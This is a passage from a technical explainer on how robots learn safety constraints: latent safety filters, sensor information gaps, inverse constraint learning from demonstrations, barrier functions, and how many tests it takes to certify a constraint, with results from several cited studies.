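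The last step is to solve the recursion for V, using the world model instead of the formula f and the classifier instead of a hand-written ℓ. Because there are so many numbers, the researchers had to approximate V. They used reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error. Each trial starts from a recorded image and continues inside the world model, so mistakes don't spill real sweets. This produces an estimate of V and a fallback controller that takes over when a proposed action would make V too low. The researchers call this combination a latent safety filter.

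The recursion provides the early warning that the labels lack. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over. In one failed run, the classifier first detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

### How well the filter works

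Measuring a learned filter's errors requires a problem with a known answer. Nakamura and colleagues used a simulated car that drives at constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. The car's state has only three numbers, so a computer can solve the recursion almost exactly on a grid. They compared two learned filters with this solution. One was a latent filter that received camera images and the car's heading. The other used the same learning method but received the true state, dynamics and failure set.

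| | Filter with the true state | Filter with images |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states kept safe, out of 250 that can be | 246 | 240 |
| False safe errors, share of all states | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False unsafe errors, share of all states | 0.8% | 2.1% |

Learning everything from images therefore made performance only slightly worse here, and the extra errors were mostly on the cautious side. But the task was easy to learn from data, because the car had driven at random 2,000 times and the simulator had labelled every image correctly.

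The sweets were harder. To get a controller that often spilled them, the researchers trained one on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. They had sealed the opening from the inside, so the demonstrations looked harmless. With an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, a reduction of 63.6%. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, and the fourth about a quarter of the bag. The filter also did not interfere with a good controller, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

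A failure rate of about one in four is tolerable for sweets but not for boiling water. The true rate is also uncertain, since 4 failures in 15 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 52%. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) classes such filters as empirical safeguards without strict guarantees. The world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can each be wrong, and Nakamura and colleagues leave open how errors in one affect the others.

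### What the recordings leave out

Gaps in the recordings cause errors in a learned filter, and the direction of the error depends on what is missing. In a second test with the simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model only on drives that went straight or turned left. The resulting filter was too pessimistic. It marked states as unsafe whenever the car needed to turn right to get past the obstacle, because the training data contained no right turns. These false unsafe errors make the car less useful but don't cause a collision.

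If the recordings contain no failures, the filter will mistake dangerous situations for safe ones. A world model needs examples of spills in its training data to predict them, which is why the data included the 150 spilled bags. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how a model can predict harmless outcomes for dangerous actions, which makes V too high, so the filter steps in late. The paper's remedy is to compare each prediction with the sensor readings that follow. When the errors grow, the filter considers a wider range of possible latent states and uses the lowest V among them.

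Such a gap can be hard to notice when new objects look familiar. The researchers trained the sweets filter on red Skittles bags on a wooden table. It still prevented spills when they changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and feel more like paper. They suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the transition model had no data on how those bags move. Tests that varied only colours and backgrounds would not have revealed this failure.

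### When the sensors cannot show the danger

More recordings don't help if the sensors miss the relevant quantity. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter has to lift the pan before the wax exceeds 72°C. They trained one filter on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recorded lifts. Both filters learned from the same labels, which were generated automatically from the infrared camera.

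In 20 trials each, the filter with both cameras always lifted the pan in time. The filter with only the colour camera failed in 85% of trials. Wax that is about to overheat can look much like wax that is not, and a correct label on an uninformative image teaches a classifier very little. (Twenty successes in 20 trials are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 80%.)

Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the sensors do not reveal whether the system is failing now. In one simulation, a vehicle heats up while it stands on a hot disc, but it looks burnt in the colour images only after it has left. A filter trained on these images kept the vehicle on the disc, where no image ever showed a failure, and the vehicle overheated. With infrared images added, the filter drove the vehicle off the disc in time.

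The better sensor can help even if it is available only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third filter that received colour images but had to predict the infrared images as well. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera, but often much too early and at widely varying temperatures. The world model had apparently learned from the infrared data that lifting cools the wax, but the colour images still did not show when lifting was necessary. A laboratory can therefore use an expensive sensor during training to improve a cheaper robot, though with more false unsafe errors.

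### A test to run before paying for labels

An estimation gap can be found before anyone builds a filter. The test that Kim and colleagues propose measures the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I by H(Y) gives a score that is 0 if the image gives no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines the label. If one image in ten shows overheated wax, H(Y) is 0.47 bits. An image with a score of 0.221 then removes only 0.10 bits of uncertainty, and one with a score of 0.801 removes 0.38.

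The true value is hard to compute, so the researchers estimate a lower bound. They pass labelled images through the encoder, train a linear classifier on the outputs, and measure how much the classifier's predicted probabilities reduce uncertainty about the labels of new images.

| Task and sensor | Mutual information, share of maximum | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
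| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

Plain accuracy did not reveal the problem with the wax. Accuracy from colour images was 87%, but failures are rare in such data. If one image in ten is unsafe, a classifier that calls every image safe is right 90% of the time and detects no failures. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on safe images and the accuracy on unsafe ones, so that classifier would score 0.5. The colour camera's score of 0.626 is not much better. Mutual information separates the two cameras more sharply, but balanced accuracy is simpler and would also have revealed the problem.

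The practical rule is to check that the sensors capture the safety information before collecting more labels. For the wax, this check took only 40 labelled trajectories, four of which the researchers kept for the final evaluation. Four are enough to tell 0.221 from 0.801, but probably not to choose between two sensors of similar quality.

A low score can mean either that the image lacks the necessary information or that the encoder discarded it. Only missing information calls for a new sensor. Mootz and colleagues prove that if two situations look identical to the sensors, no encoder can separate them. If the images differ but the latent states do not, a second encoder can recover the difference. Training an encoder on the safety labels is therefore worth trying before buying a new sensor.

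Their own measure, the overlap, expresses this loss as the share of safe actions a filter must refuse to block every unsafe one. To compute it, they sort recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and similar actions, and the filter makes one decision per cell. Suppose one cell holds 60 safe actions and no unsafe ones, another 30 safe and 2 unsafe, and another 10 safe and 20 unsafe. The filter has to refuse the last two cells, which contain 40 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 40%. In the maze experiment, the separate safety encoder, whose filter refused fewer safe actions, also had a lower overlap than either the planner's unchanged world model or one trained with the safety labels.

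### Failures that are visible only afterwards

A sensor can pass this test and still be inadequate. In the rice task, a robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and the constraint is not to spill any. A colour camera shows spilled rice clearly, which is why it scored 0.962. But it cannot show whether the bottle is full, so it gives little warning of a spill. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap. A touch sensor in the gripper is poor at detecting a spill but helps to tell a full bottle from an empty one.

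Finding a prediction gap requires running the world model forward and comparing its predictions with what happened. Averages can mislead here too. Over sequences of 16 steps, the models with and without touch had almost the same overall score, but when they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times in four. The difference was obvious in 50 trials with a full bottle. The colour-only model had put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one, while the model with touch did so once.

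The researchers then used recorded spills to lower each filter's alarm threshold, aiming for each filter to let through about 12% of the movements that cause spills. This made the two filters equally safe, but they still differed in usefulness.

| Bottle | Pours allowed, colour only | Pours allowed, colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

An empty bottle cannot spill, so every refusal in the second row is a false unsafe error. The colour-only filter refused 82% of these harmless movements because it could barely tell the two bottles apart. Adjusting the threshold can make up for a missing sensor, but the robot then does much less of its work.

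### When people know the form of the rule but not the numbers

Sometimes an expert can write most of a constraint. For example, they may know that a robot must stay between two boundaries but not exactly where the boundaries are. Labels are then needed only to estimate the missing numbers, which takes far fewer labels than training a classifier on images.

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, write the form of the constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. One of their templates reads "always not (x < a or x > b)", where x is the robot's position and a and b are unknown. The method starts with 10 safe and 10 unsafe trajectories and picks the values that misclassify the fewest trajectories, giving both groups equal weight. It then trains a controller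 under this rule and runs it 50 times. An expert labels each run as safe or unsafe, and the method refits the values. It repeats this process until at least 75% or 90% of the runs are safe, depending on the task.

| Simulated task | Rounds | Labels, approximately | True values | Learned values | Trajectories misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay between two boundaries | 9 | 470 | −1.20 and 1.00 | −0.93 and 1.06 | 2.5% |
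| Avoid eight round hazards | 17 | 870 | 16 coordinates | centres up to 0.60 off | 5.3% |
| Stay below a speed limit | 6 | 320 | 3.21 | 3.35 | 0% |

The learned rules are readable, so an expert can inspect them and correct a number. A rule can still be wrong when its error rate on labelled data is low. The learned speed limit is 4% too high but misclassifies nothing, presumably because no labelled run had a top speed between the learned and true limits. In the boundary task, the left boundary is too strict and the right one is slightly too loose. The eight hazards each have a radius of 0.40, so a learned centre that is 0.60 off lies outside the real hazard. Controllers trained with the learned hazards broke the true constraint about 24 times per run, compared with 5 times for those trained with the true positions and 49 for those trained with no constraint.

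These results are probably somewhat optimistic because the labels came from a script instead of an expert, and the script contained the true rule and never made a mistake. The method also needs runs that break the rule, which do no harm in a simulator.

Learning without a template is more flexible but much more demanding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) learned rules that depend on the past as well as on the current state. One rule limits a walking robot's average speed over the last 50 time steps, and another limits a vehicle to spending at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a zone. A neural network with a memory processes a trajectory step by step and gives each step a probability of being safe. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the whole trajectory is safe, so one clearly dangerous step is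 enough for the trajectory to be rated unsafe. An expert therefore only has to label the whole trajectory, and the network learns which steps made it unsafe.

The network classified 97–99% of trajectories correctly, but it trained on about 400,000 per task, again labelled by a script. That is several hundred times as many as Yifru and Baheri used. The ratio is only a rough guide to how much labelling a template saves, because the tasks differ and Low and Kumar did not try to find the smallest sufficient number. But labelling 400,000 trajectories by hand would be too expensive, so if an expert can write the form of a rule, it makes sense to use that form.

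### Changing the constraint after training

An engineer can change a written limit in seconds, but normally has to retrain a latent safety filter when the definition of failure changes. Two recent projects try to remove this disadvantage.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the filter a picture of the outcome to avoid. The filter measures how similar the current latent state is to the picture and treats anything above a set similarity as failure. During training, randomly chosen images from the recordings serve as possible failures. The researchers tested the filter on a robot arm that sweeps small objects across a table. When they showed it a forbidden area that lay between two areas used to train conventional filters, it detected the danger, but the three conventional filters did not.

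However, in a simulated driving task, the adaptable filter rated 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1% for a conventional one, although the researchers tested it on 50 different constraints and the conventional filter on only one. It also needs more detailed labels, because its similarity measure learns from the positions of objects in each image, while an ordinary classifier needs only a yes or no label. Comparing the world model's raw latent states directly avoids this labelling, but then the filter rated 48% of unsafe states as safe. The method also assumes that the picture resembles something in the training data.

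Describing a failure in words is easier than supplying pictures of it. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that takes a constraint in plain language, such as an instruction to avoid a particular object. They built a separate filter because adding such instructions to a robot's ordinary commands can have little effect on what it does. The filter reduced violations in simulated tasks, but it only partly generalised to constraints that were not in its training data. That is a serious limitation for a safety device, since a user who types a new constraint has no easy way to know whether it will work.

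Tabbara and colleagues also examined whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could do the labelling. They assembled 5,000 simulated trajectories, 88.6% of which contain a violation. A person still has to decide what to ask such a model. Tabbara and colleagues counted any disturbance of a protected object as a failure, including a slight push, whereas Nakamura and colleagues had explicitly allowed slight pushes in the task with the red blocks.

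### Filters that correct an action instead of stopping it

The original latent filter does nothing until the last moment and then hands control to the fallback controller. This prevents spills but can also prevent the robot from finishing its task. A control barrier function would allow smaller and earlier corrections. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons why the learned V does not work as a control barrier function.

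One reason is that the labels only mark each state as safe or failed. The classifier learns to give nearly the same high score to all safe states and nearly the same low score to all failures, with a sharp drop between them. V takes on the same shape, so a filter that compares several possible actions gets almost equal values for them until it reaches the drop. Using the same labels, the researchers take pairs of one safe and one failed latent state, pick points on the straight line between them, and penalise the classifier if its slope there differs from a chosen value. This makes the score fall gradually. In a simulated driving task, the largest jump in the score from one time step to the next fell by 86%.

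The other reason is that the fallback controller's cautious behaviour dominates the training of V, so the estimate is poor for the actions a robot takes when it is trying to do its job. To fix this, the researchers took half of the training runs from the robot's ordinary controller. In a test on the real arm, a filter without this change let sweets spill in 20% of trials.

They then compared the filters on the sweets task, with 60 runs each from three starting positions.

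| Filter | Spilled | Stopped without lifting the bag | Lifted the bag safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the fallback controller | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, no slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function with slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switching filter, every run that would have ended in a spill ended in a standstill instead, so the robot completed its task no more often than before. The smoother filter guided the arm to a safer grip in many of these runs, and the success rate doubled with no spills. Most of the remaining standstills came from one starting position, where the filter's corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations its ordinary controller had not been trained for.

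## Can a constraint be inferred from examples of safe behaviour?

Nakamura and colleagues had to record 150 spills to learn what a spill looks like, but nobody can collect examples of a kitchen knife cutting a person's arm in the same way. Demonstrations, recordings of an expert doing the job safely, are usually much easier to get. They contain no failures, but they can still help show what is forbidden. An expert who wants to save time or effort sometimes passes up a quicker or easier way of doing the job, and if nothing else explains this, that way was probably forbidden. Inverse constraint learning algorithms use this reasoning to infer constraints from demonstrations.

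### What a detour reveals

Suppose a robot moves on a three-by-three grid, one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. An expert has to steer it from the left end of the middle row to the right end in as few moves as possible. The direct route takes two moves, but the expert steers the robot up, along the top row and back down, which takes four.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | visited | visited | visited |
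| Middle | start | forbidden | goal |
| Bottom | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Before the demonstration, any of the nine cells could be forbidden, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible constraints. The expert visited five cells, so those are permitted and 16 possibilities remain. The only route shorter than four moves goes through the centre, so the centre must be forbidden, which leaves 8.

We cannot tell from the demonstration whether the bottom cells are forbidden too. A route along the bottom row also takes four moves, so the expert had no reason to prefer it and might have chosen the demonstrated route either way. Inferring that the centre is forbidden also depends on knowing what the expert wanted. If the centre was permitted but bumpy and the expert cared about comfort, a program that only counts moves would wrongly infer that the centre was forbidden.

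More demonstrations can answer some of these questions. If an expert drives the robot along the bottom row, all three cells in that row must be permitted. But no demonstration can show what is inside a large obstacle. Every route to the middle of a three-by-three block of forbidden cells crosses the block's outer cells first, so a detour around the block gives no information about the middle. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) proves more generally that safe demonstrations can identify with certainty only an outer shell of the forbidden region, no thicker than the distance the system can travel in one time step. This matters little if the same robot uses the constraint, because it cannot get inside the region without crossing the shell.

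### Sampling the cheaper routes

On a small grid, a program can list every route that scores better than the expert's on the objective the expert is optimising. A car has infinitely many such trajectories, so Chou and colleagues sample them. Their method starts from the demonstration and repeatedly changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeping to trajectories that are physically possible, reach the same goal and score better. If the expert's trajectory was the best one the unknown constraint allowed, each of these must break the constraint somewhere.

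The method then divides the space into cells and looks for a value O(z) for each cell z, 1 if it is forbidden and 0 if not, such that:

- the sum of O(z) along every demonstration is 0
- the sum of O(z) along every cheaper trajectory is at least 1

The program tests whether a cell is certainly forbidden by assuming that it is permitted and checking whether any solution remains. If a trajectory through 20 unexplored cells does better on the task objective than the demonstration, this shows only that at least one of those cells is forbidden. The method therefore also varies short pieces of a demonstration while keeping the rest fixed. If changing a single point produces a better trajectory, that point must be forbidden.

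Chou and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped obstacle and counted how many constraints remained possible.

| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the cells the expert visited | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using the cheaper routes as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three possibilities are that one cell is forbidden, that another is, or that both are. Every usable shorter route through one of these cells also passes through the other, so no further task would distinguish the three possibilities.

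How much a demonstration reveals about a constraint depends on what the expert is minimising. If the expert is minimising distance, driving straight along a wall reveals nothing about the wall, because that route would be the shortest even if the wall weren't there.

This method needs a lot of prior knowledge: the expert's cost function, a model of the dynamics, and a limit on how far the expert is from optimal. If a demonstration's cost may be up to 10% above the optimum, only trajectories with less than 1/1.1 (about 91%) of the demonstration's cost are certainly forbidden. For people steering a simulated car, the researchers treated trajectories below 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly forbidden, and reduced the probability of being forbidden steadily to zero between 90% and 100%. The errors were the largest in any of their experiments. With more prior knowledge, the method needs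 much less data. When the researchers specified that the constraint was a limit on the slope of the ground, the program recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration.

### A loop between a controller and a constraint

A grid becomes impractical when a constraint depends on many variables. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can use a neural network instead, and it finds the cheaper behaviour by training a controller. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe it as a game between two programs. The policy player trains a controller to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The constraint player then picks the constraint c that best separates this controller from the expert:

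maximise J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

Here J is the total penalty that c assigns to a run, π is the trained controller and π_E is the expert. On the nine-cell grid, the first controller has no constraint and drives through the centre. The expert never does, so the constraint player penalises the centre, and the next controller has to go around it.

The method requires a known reward, but it can use a simulator instead of a formula for the dynamics, and the simulator does not have to include the unknown constraint. With enough rounds, at least one of the learned constraints produces a controller that earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint at most slightly more than the expert does. This guarantee holds even if the expert is not optimal, but it covers only the controller's behaviour on the demonstrated task. The learned constraint may still be wrong elsewhere.

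A constraint inferred from safe behaviour is often wrong, because reinforcement learning usually adds randomness that sends the controller into every reachable state. The best-scoring constraint then forbids everything the expert did not do. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) scores actions by a mixture of expected reward and estimated safety, to balance caution against rewarding behaviour that may include unsafe steps.

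### Several tasks, one constraint

A better remedy is to collect demonstrations of different tasks that share a constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. Kim, Swamy and colleagues train a separate controller for each task and learn a single constraint that all the controllers must respect. One expert may avoid a state only because its task doesn't require going there. Experts doing other tasks will often visit that state, which is evidence that it is safe.

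In one experiment, researchers tried to infer a constraint from examples of safe behaviour, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a penalty. The robot had ten tasks, each with its own start and goal. A constraint learned from one task contained walls that did not exist, and these blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them afterwards also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

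Ten tasks were enough for a usable map, but proving that the constraint is unique takes many more. The researchers' condition requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must prevent each expert from earning a higher reward. For nine cells and four moves, that is 36 experts. They consider this too demanding and offer a weaker guarantee, which covers average performance on new tasks of the same kind as the demonstrated ones. In their bound, halving the tolerated error requires four times as many tasks.

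### When the goal or the dynamics are unknown

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer a safe set of behaviours from demonstrations without knowing the demonstrators' goals or the environment's dynamics. The method describes each demonstrator by average quantities. Suppose one safe driver spends 10 seconds per hour close behind other cars and 2 seconds near the edge of the lane, and another spends 2 and 8 seconds. A driver who splits time equally between the two styles averages 6 and 5. If the constraint limits a weighted sum of these quantities and both drivers satisfy it, the mixture does too. The method permits all such mixtures and nothing else. The paper proves that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

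Inferring the expert's goal instead of the constraint, as inverse reinforcement learning does, can be unsafe when a robot then pursues that goal. Suppose a rule allows a driver to use a risky shortcut on at most half of all trips, and the expert uses it on exactly half. A reward function explains this behaviour only if both routes earn the same reward, so a robot maximising that reward could take the shortcut on every trip.

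*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that still needs the expert's goal but learns the dynamics from the demonstrations. The method takes short stretches of a demonstration, randomly changes the actions, and uses the learned model to predict the result, so nobody has to carry out forbidden behaviour. If a changed stretch would bring more reward than the original, including the reward still available afterwards, the method treats the changed stretch as forbidden.

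In four simulated mazes, the learned and true forbidden areas overlapped by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, reached 0.425, although it also had data from runs that might break the constraint. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, using 50,000 recorded steps instead of 250,000. A planner that used the learned constraints in the mazes still spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 0% to 6% with the true map. The learned dynamics are also least reliable away from the demonstrations, where the changed stretches lead.

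| Method | Expert's goal | Dynamics | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | known | known model | expert close to optimal |
| Kim, Swamy and colleagues | known for each task | simulator | many training runs |
| Lindner and colleagues | unknown | unknown | constraint linear in chosen quantities |
| Zhang and colleagues | known | learned from demonstrations | expert close to optimal |

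### A learned constraint belongs to one machine

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, these methods recover the unsafe set, which contains every state from which failure is unavoidable. Control engineers call this set the backward reachable tube. Many researchers had assumed that the methods recover the failure set, such as the positions of the trees in a forest. But a driver who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting one is unavoidable. The demonstrations are the same whether the driver's rule is to avoid the failure set or the whole unsafe set, so no algorithm can determine from them which rule the driver followed.

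The rest of the proof uses the constraint player's best score for a state, which is the logarithm of how often the unconstrained controller visits the state divided by how often the expert does. This score is infinite on the unsafe set, because the unconstrained controller visits every state at least occasionally and the expert never visits an unsafe one. It is finite everywhere else, provided that the demonstrations cover all the safe states.

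In the braking car example, a careful driver on a dry road never drives at 100 km/h within 56 m of the obstacle. A constraint learned from this driver reflects the car's braking rate, although nobody measured it. This avoids computing the unsafe set from a model, but it ties the constraint to one car on one kind of road.

Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated vehicles, one agile and one sluggish, steering around the same round obstacle. They learned a constraint for each vehicle from about 200 demonstrations. Each constraint resembled the unsafe set they had computed separately for that vehicle, and the sluggish vehicle's was larger. Most errors came from regions with few demonstrations.

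Moving a constraint to another machine can therefore cause either kind of error. A constraint learned on a wet road makes a car brake too early on a dry one. If the constraint was learned on a dry road and the filter only checks whether the car is about to enter the learned set, the car brakes too late on a wet one. The designer can prevent the late braking by treating the learned set as a new failure set and recomputing the unsafe set with the new machine's dynamics, which gives the correct 80 m for the wet road. If the learned set is accurate, the recomputed set always contains the new machine's true unsafe set, but it can be larger than necessary. The excess disappears if the demonstrating machine was so agile that its unsafe set was hardly larger than the failure set.

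The researchers also suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. They have not tested this, and the resulting constraint could only be as close to the failure set as the most agile machine allows.

### Moving rules between tasks

A constraint can also fail to transfer when the machine stays the same. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) learn readable rules by finding ranges of speed, distance and other quantities that contain the expert's behaviour. They first forbid everything outside these ranges, then train a controller and delete the rules it almost never breaks, reasoning that a rule matters only if following it reduces the reward.

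They tested the rules on two simulated robots, a simple one called Point and a two-wheeled one called Car. In the Goal task, the robot has to reach a place while avoiding hazards, and in the Push task it also has to push a box there. The cost in the table measures violations of the true constraint.

| Rules learned from | Used for | Reward | Cost | Reward with own rules | Cost with own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
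| Point, Goal | Point, Push | 0.6 | 54.5 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Point, Push | Point, Goal | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car, Goal | Point, Goal | 12.2 | 41.0 | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Point, Goal | Car, Goal | 4.9 | 35.1 | 15.1 | 33.7 |

Safety violations doubled when the rules learned from the Goal task were applied to Push, because they were too lenient, while the rules learned from Push were so strict that the robot earned almost no reward on Goal. Both tasks had the same kinds of hazards, so the rules must have captured how the expert did each task as well as what was forbidden. Rules transferred better between robots doing the same task, although the Car robot lost two-thirds of its reward when it used rules learned from the Point robot.

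### Barrier functions from demonstrations

Learning a control barrier function requires examples on both sides of the safety boundary. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes SECURE, a method that gets both kinds from users. The safe states come from demonstrations. For the unsafe side, users show nearly dangerous states, for example by moving an arm too close to a stationary robot.

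The researchers compared a learned barrier with an expert-designed one for a simulated robot that accelerates in a plane with a round obstacle. Across nine million test points, the learned barrier marked 1.9% of the safe states as unsafe and 4.1% of the unsafe states as safe. The expert-designed barrier had labelled the 800 safe and 800 unsafe states used for training, so the result measures how well a network can copy a known barrier. Human demonstrations would add gaps and mistakes.

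SECURE also worked with human data, though on a small scale. A robot had to cut food while an experimenter's arm was in the way. Without a barrier, the knife touched the arm in all ten runs. With a barrier learned from 450 safe and 450 nearly dangerous states, the knife never touched the arm in ten runs, and the robot finished the job in nine of them. (Zero contacts in ten runs is still compatible with a true contact rate of up to about 31%.) In simulation, the barrier became too lenient when there were too few nearly dangerous states. The minimum was one for every two safe states in one task and one for every four in another.

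*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) infers a constraint without examples of unsafe behaviour. The method starts with a controller that heads for the goal and ignores safety. Where the expert passes up the route this controller would take, something on that route is probably forbidden. The method uses these differences to update the constraint, updates the controller to respect it, and repeats. The learned constraint then labels simulated runs, which serve as training data for the barrier function. To measure how much worse the barrier function is when the labels are inferred, Yang and Sibai trained a second one on the true labels.

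| Simulated system | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% |

The inferred labels were nearly as good as the true ones for the simplest systems but much worse for the quadrotor, which has six state variables. About half of that gap came from a shortcut that saves training time. Without the shortcut, the collision rate was 9.3%. With two earlier methods, which treat states at the edge of the demonstrated behaviour as unsafe, the quadrotor crashed in 66% and 75% of runs.

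These figures probably overstate the method's performance, because the experts were controllers with their own barriers, not people. The method also needs a model of the dynamics. Its results depend heavily on the score above which a state counts as unsafe. Choosing that threshold well requires a way to tell which runs end in a collision, and the demonstrations alone do not provide one.

### Where demonstrations are a bargain and where they mislead

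Demonstrations are worth using when the expert's goal is easy to write down, the constraint often keeps the expert from pursuing that goal directly, and the same machine will use the result. Knowing the form of the constraint reduces the effort further. From a single run, Zhang and colleagues recovered a position limit of −3.0 as −2.98 for one simulated robot and −2.05 for another. The second estimate is too strict, probably because that robot's expert was further from optimal.

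Some constraints also have no correct value that an engineer could look up. In a test of SECURE, twelve people each spent less than an hour teaching a robot how close it could come to them while serving coffee. They gave the highest ratings when the robot learned this distance barrier from their own data and the serving skill from everyone's, though the differences were not statistically significant. One participant described the personal barrier as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone".

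Recordings of ordinary behaviour are easier to collect but more likely to mislead. Baert and colleagues learned rules from drone recordings of German motorways. In simulation, a car that followed them had fewer collisions and left the road less often than one trained with hand-designed penalties for both. But one rule forbids speeds below 20.67, presumably in metres per second (about 74 km/h). Taken literally, it would forbid braking for a traffic jam. Another rule pushes the car into the lane to its left when that lane is empty, which the researchers call debatable. Such mistakes would be much harder to find if the rules were encoded in a neural network.

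Careless experts cause the opposite error. All these methods treat what the expert did as acceptable, so if a driver has followed other cars too closely for years without an accident, the learned constraint will permit tailgating.

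## How much data does it take to trust a learned constraint?

If a learned constraint has worked in every trial so far, that is some evidence that it is safe, but probably less than it seems. Certifying a constraint often takes far more data than fitting one, because the boundary must be shown to be right even where there were no examples, not just to agree with the examples. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, fitted a barrier function to 20,000 sampled states of a simulated system with two state variables. Checking it at a uniform density would have taken 2.1 to 2.8 million samples, depending on the property they wanted to prove.

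### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a constraint fails with the same unknown probability in each of n independent tests. If that probability is ε or more, the chance of passing every test is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). To rule out such a constraint with confidence 1 − δ, this chance has to be δ or less. Solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the number of tests is about 3 divided by the failure probability.

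| Failure probability to rule out | Tests at 95% confidence | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 461 | 691 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 | 6,908 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

The number of tests needed depends more on the target failure rate than on the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes 2.3 times as many tests, while showing a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many. Failures during testing also raise the number needed. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 4,700 tests if one of them fails and about 6,300 if two do.

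The robot arm with the smoother safety filter spilled no sweets in 60 runs. By this rule, those runs exclude only spill rates above 5%, and excluding rates above 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 runs. The runs also started from only three positions, so they are weak evidence about any other position.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the tests without a failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that it is not the probability that the system is good enough.

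### Test miles and ultra-reliable software

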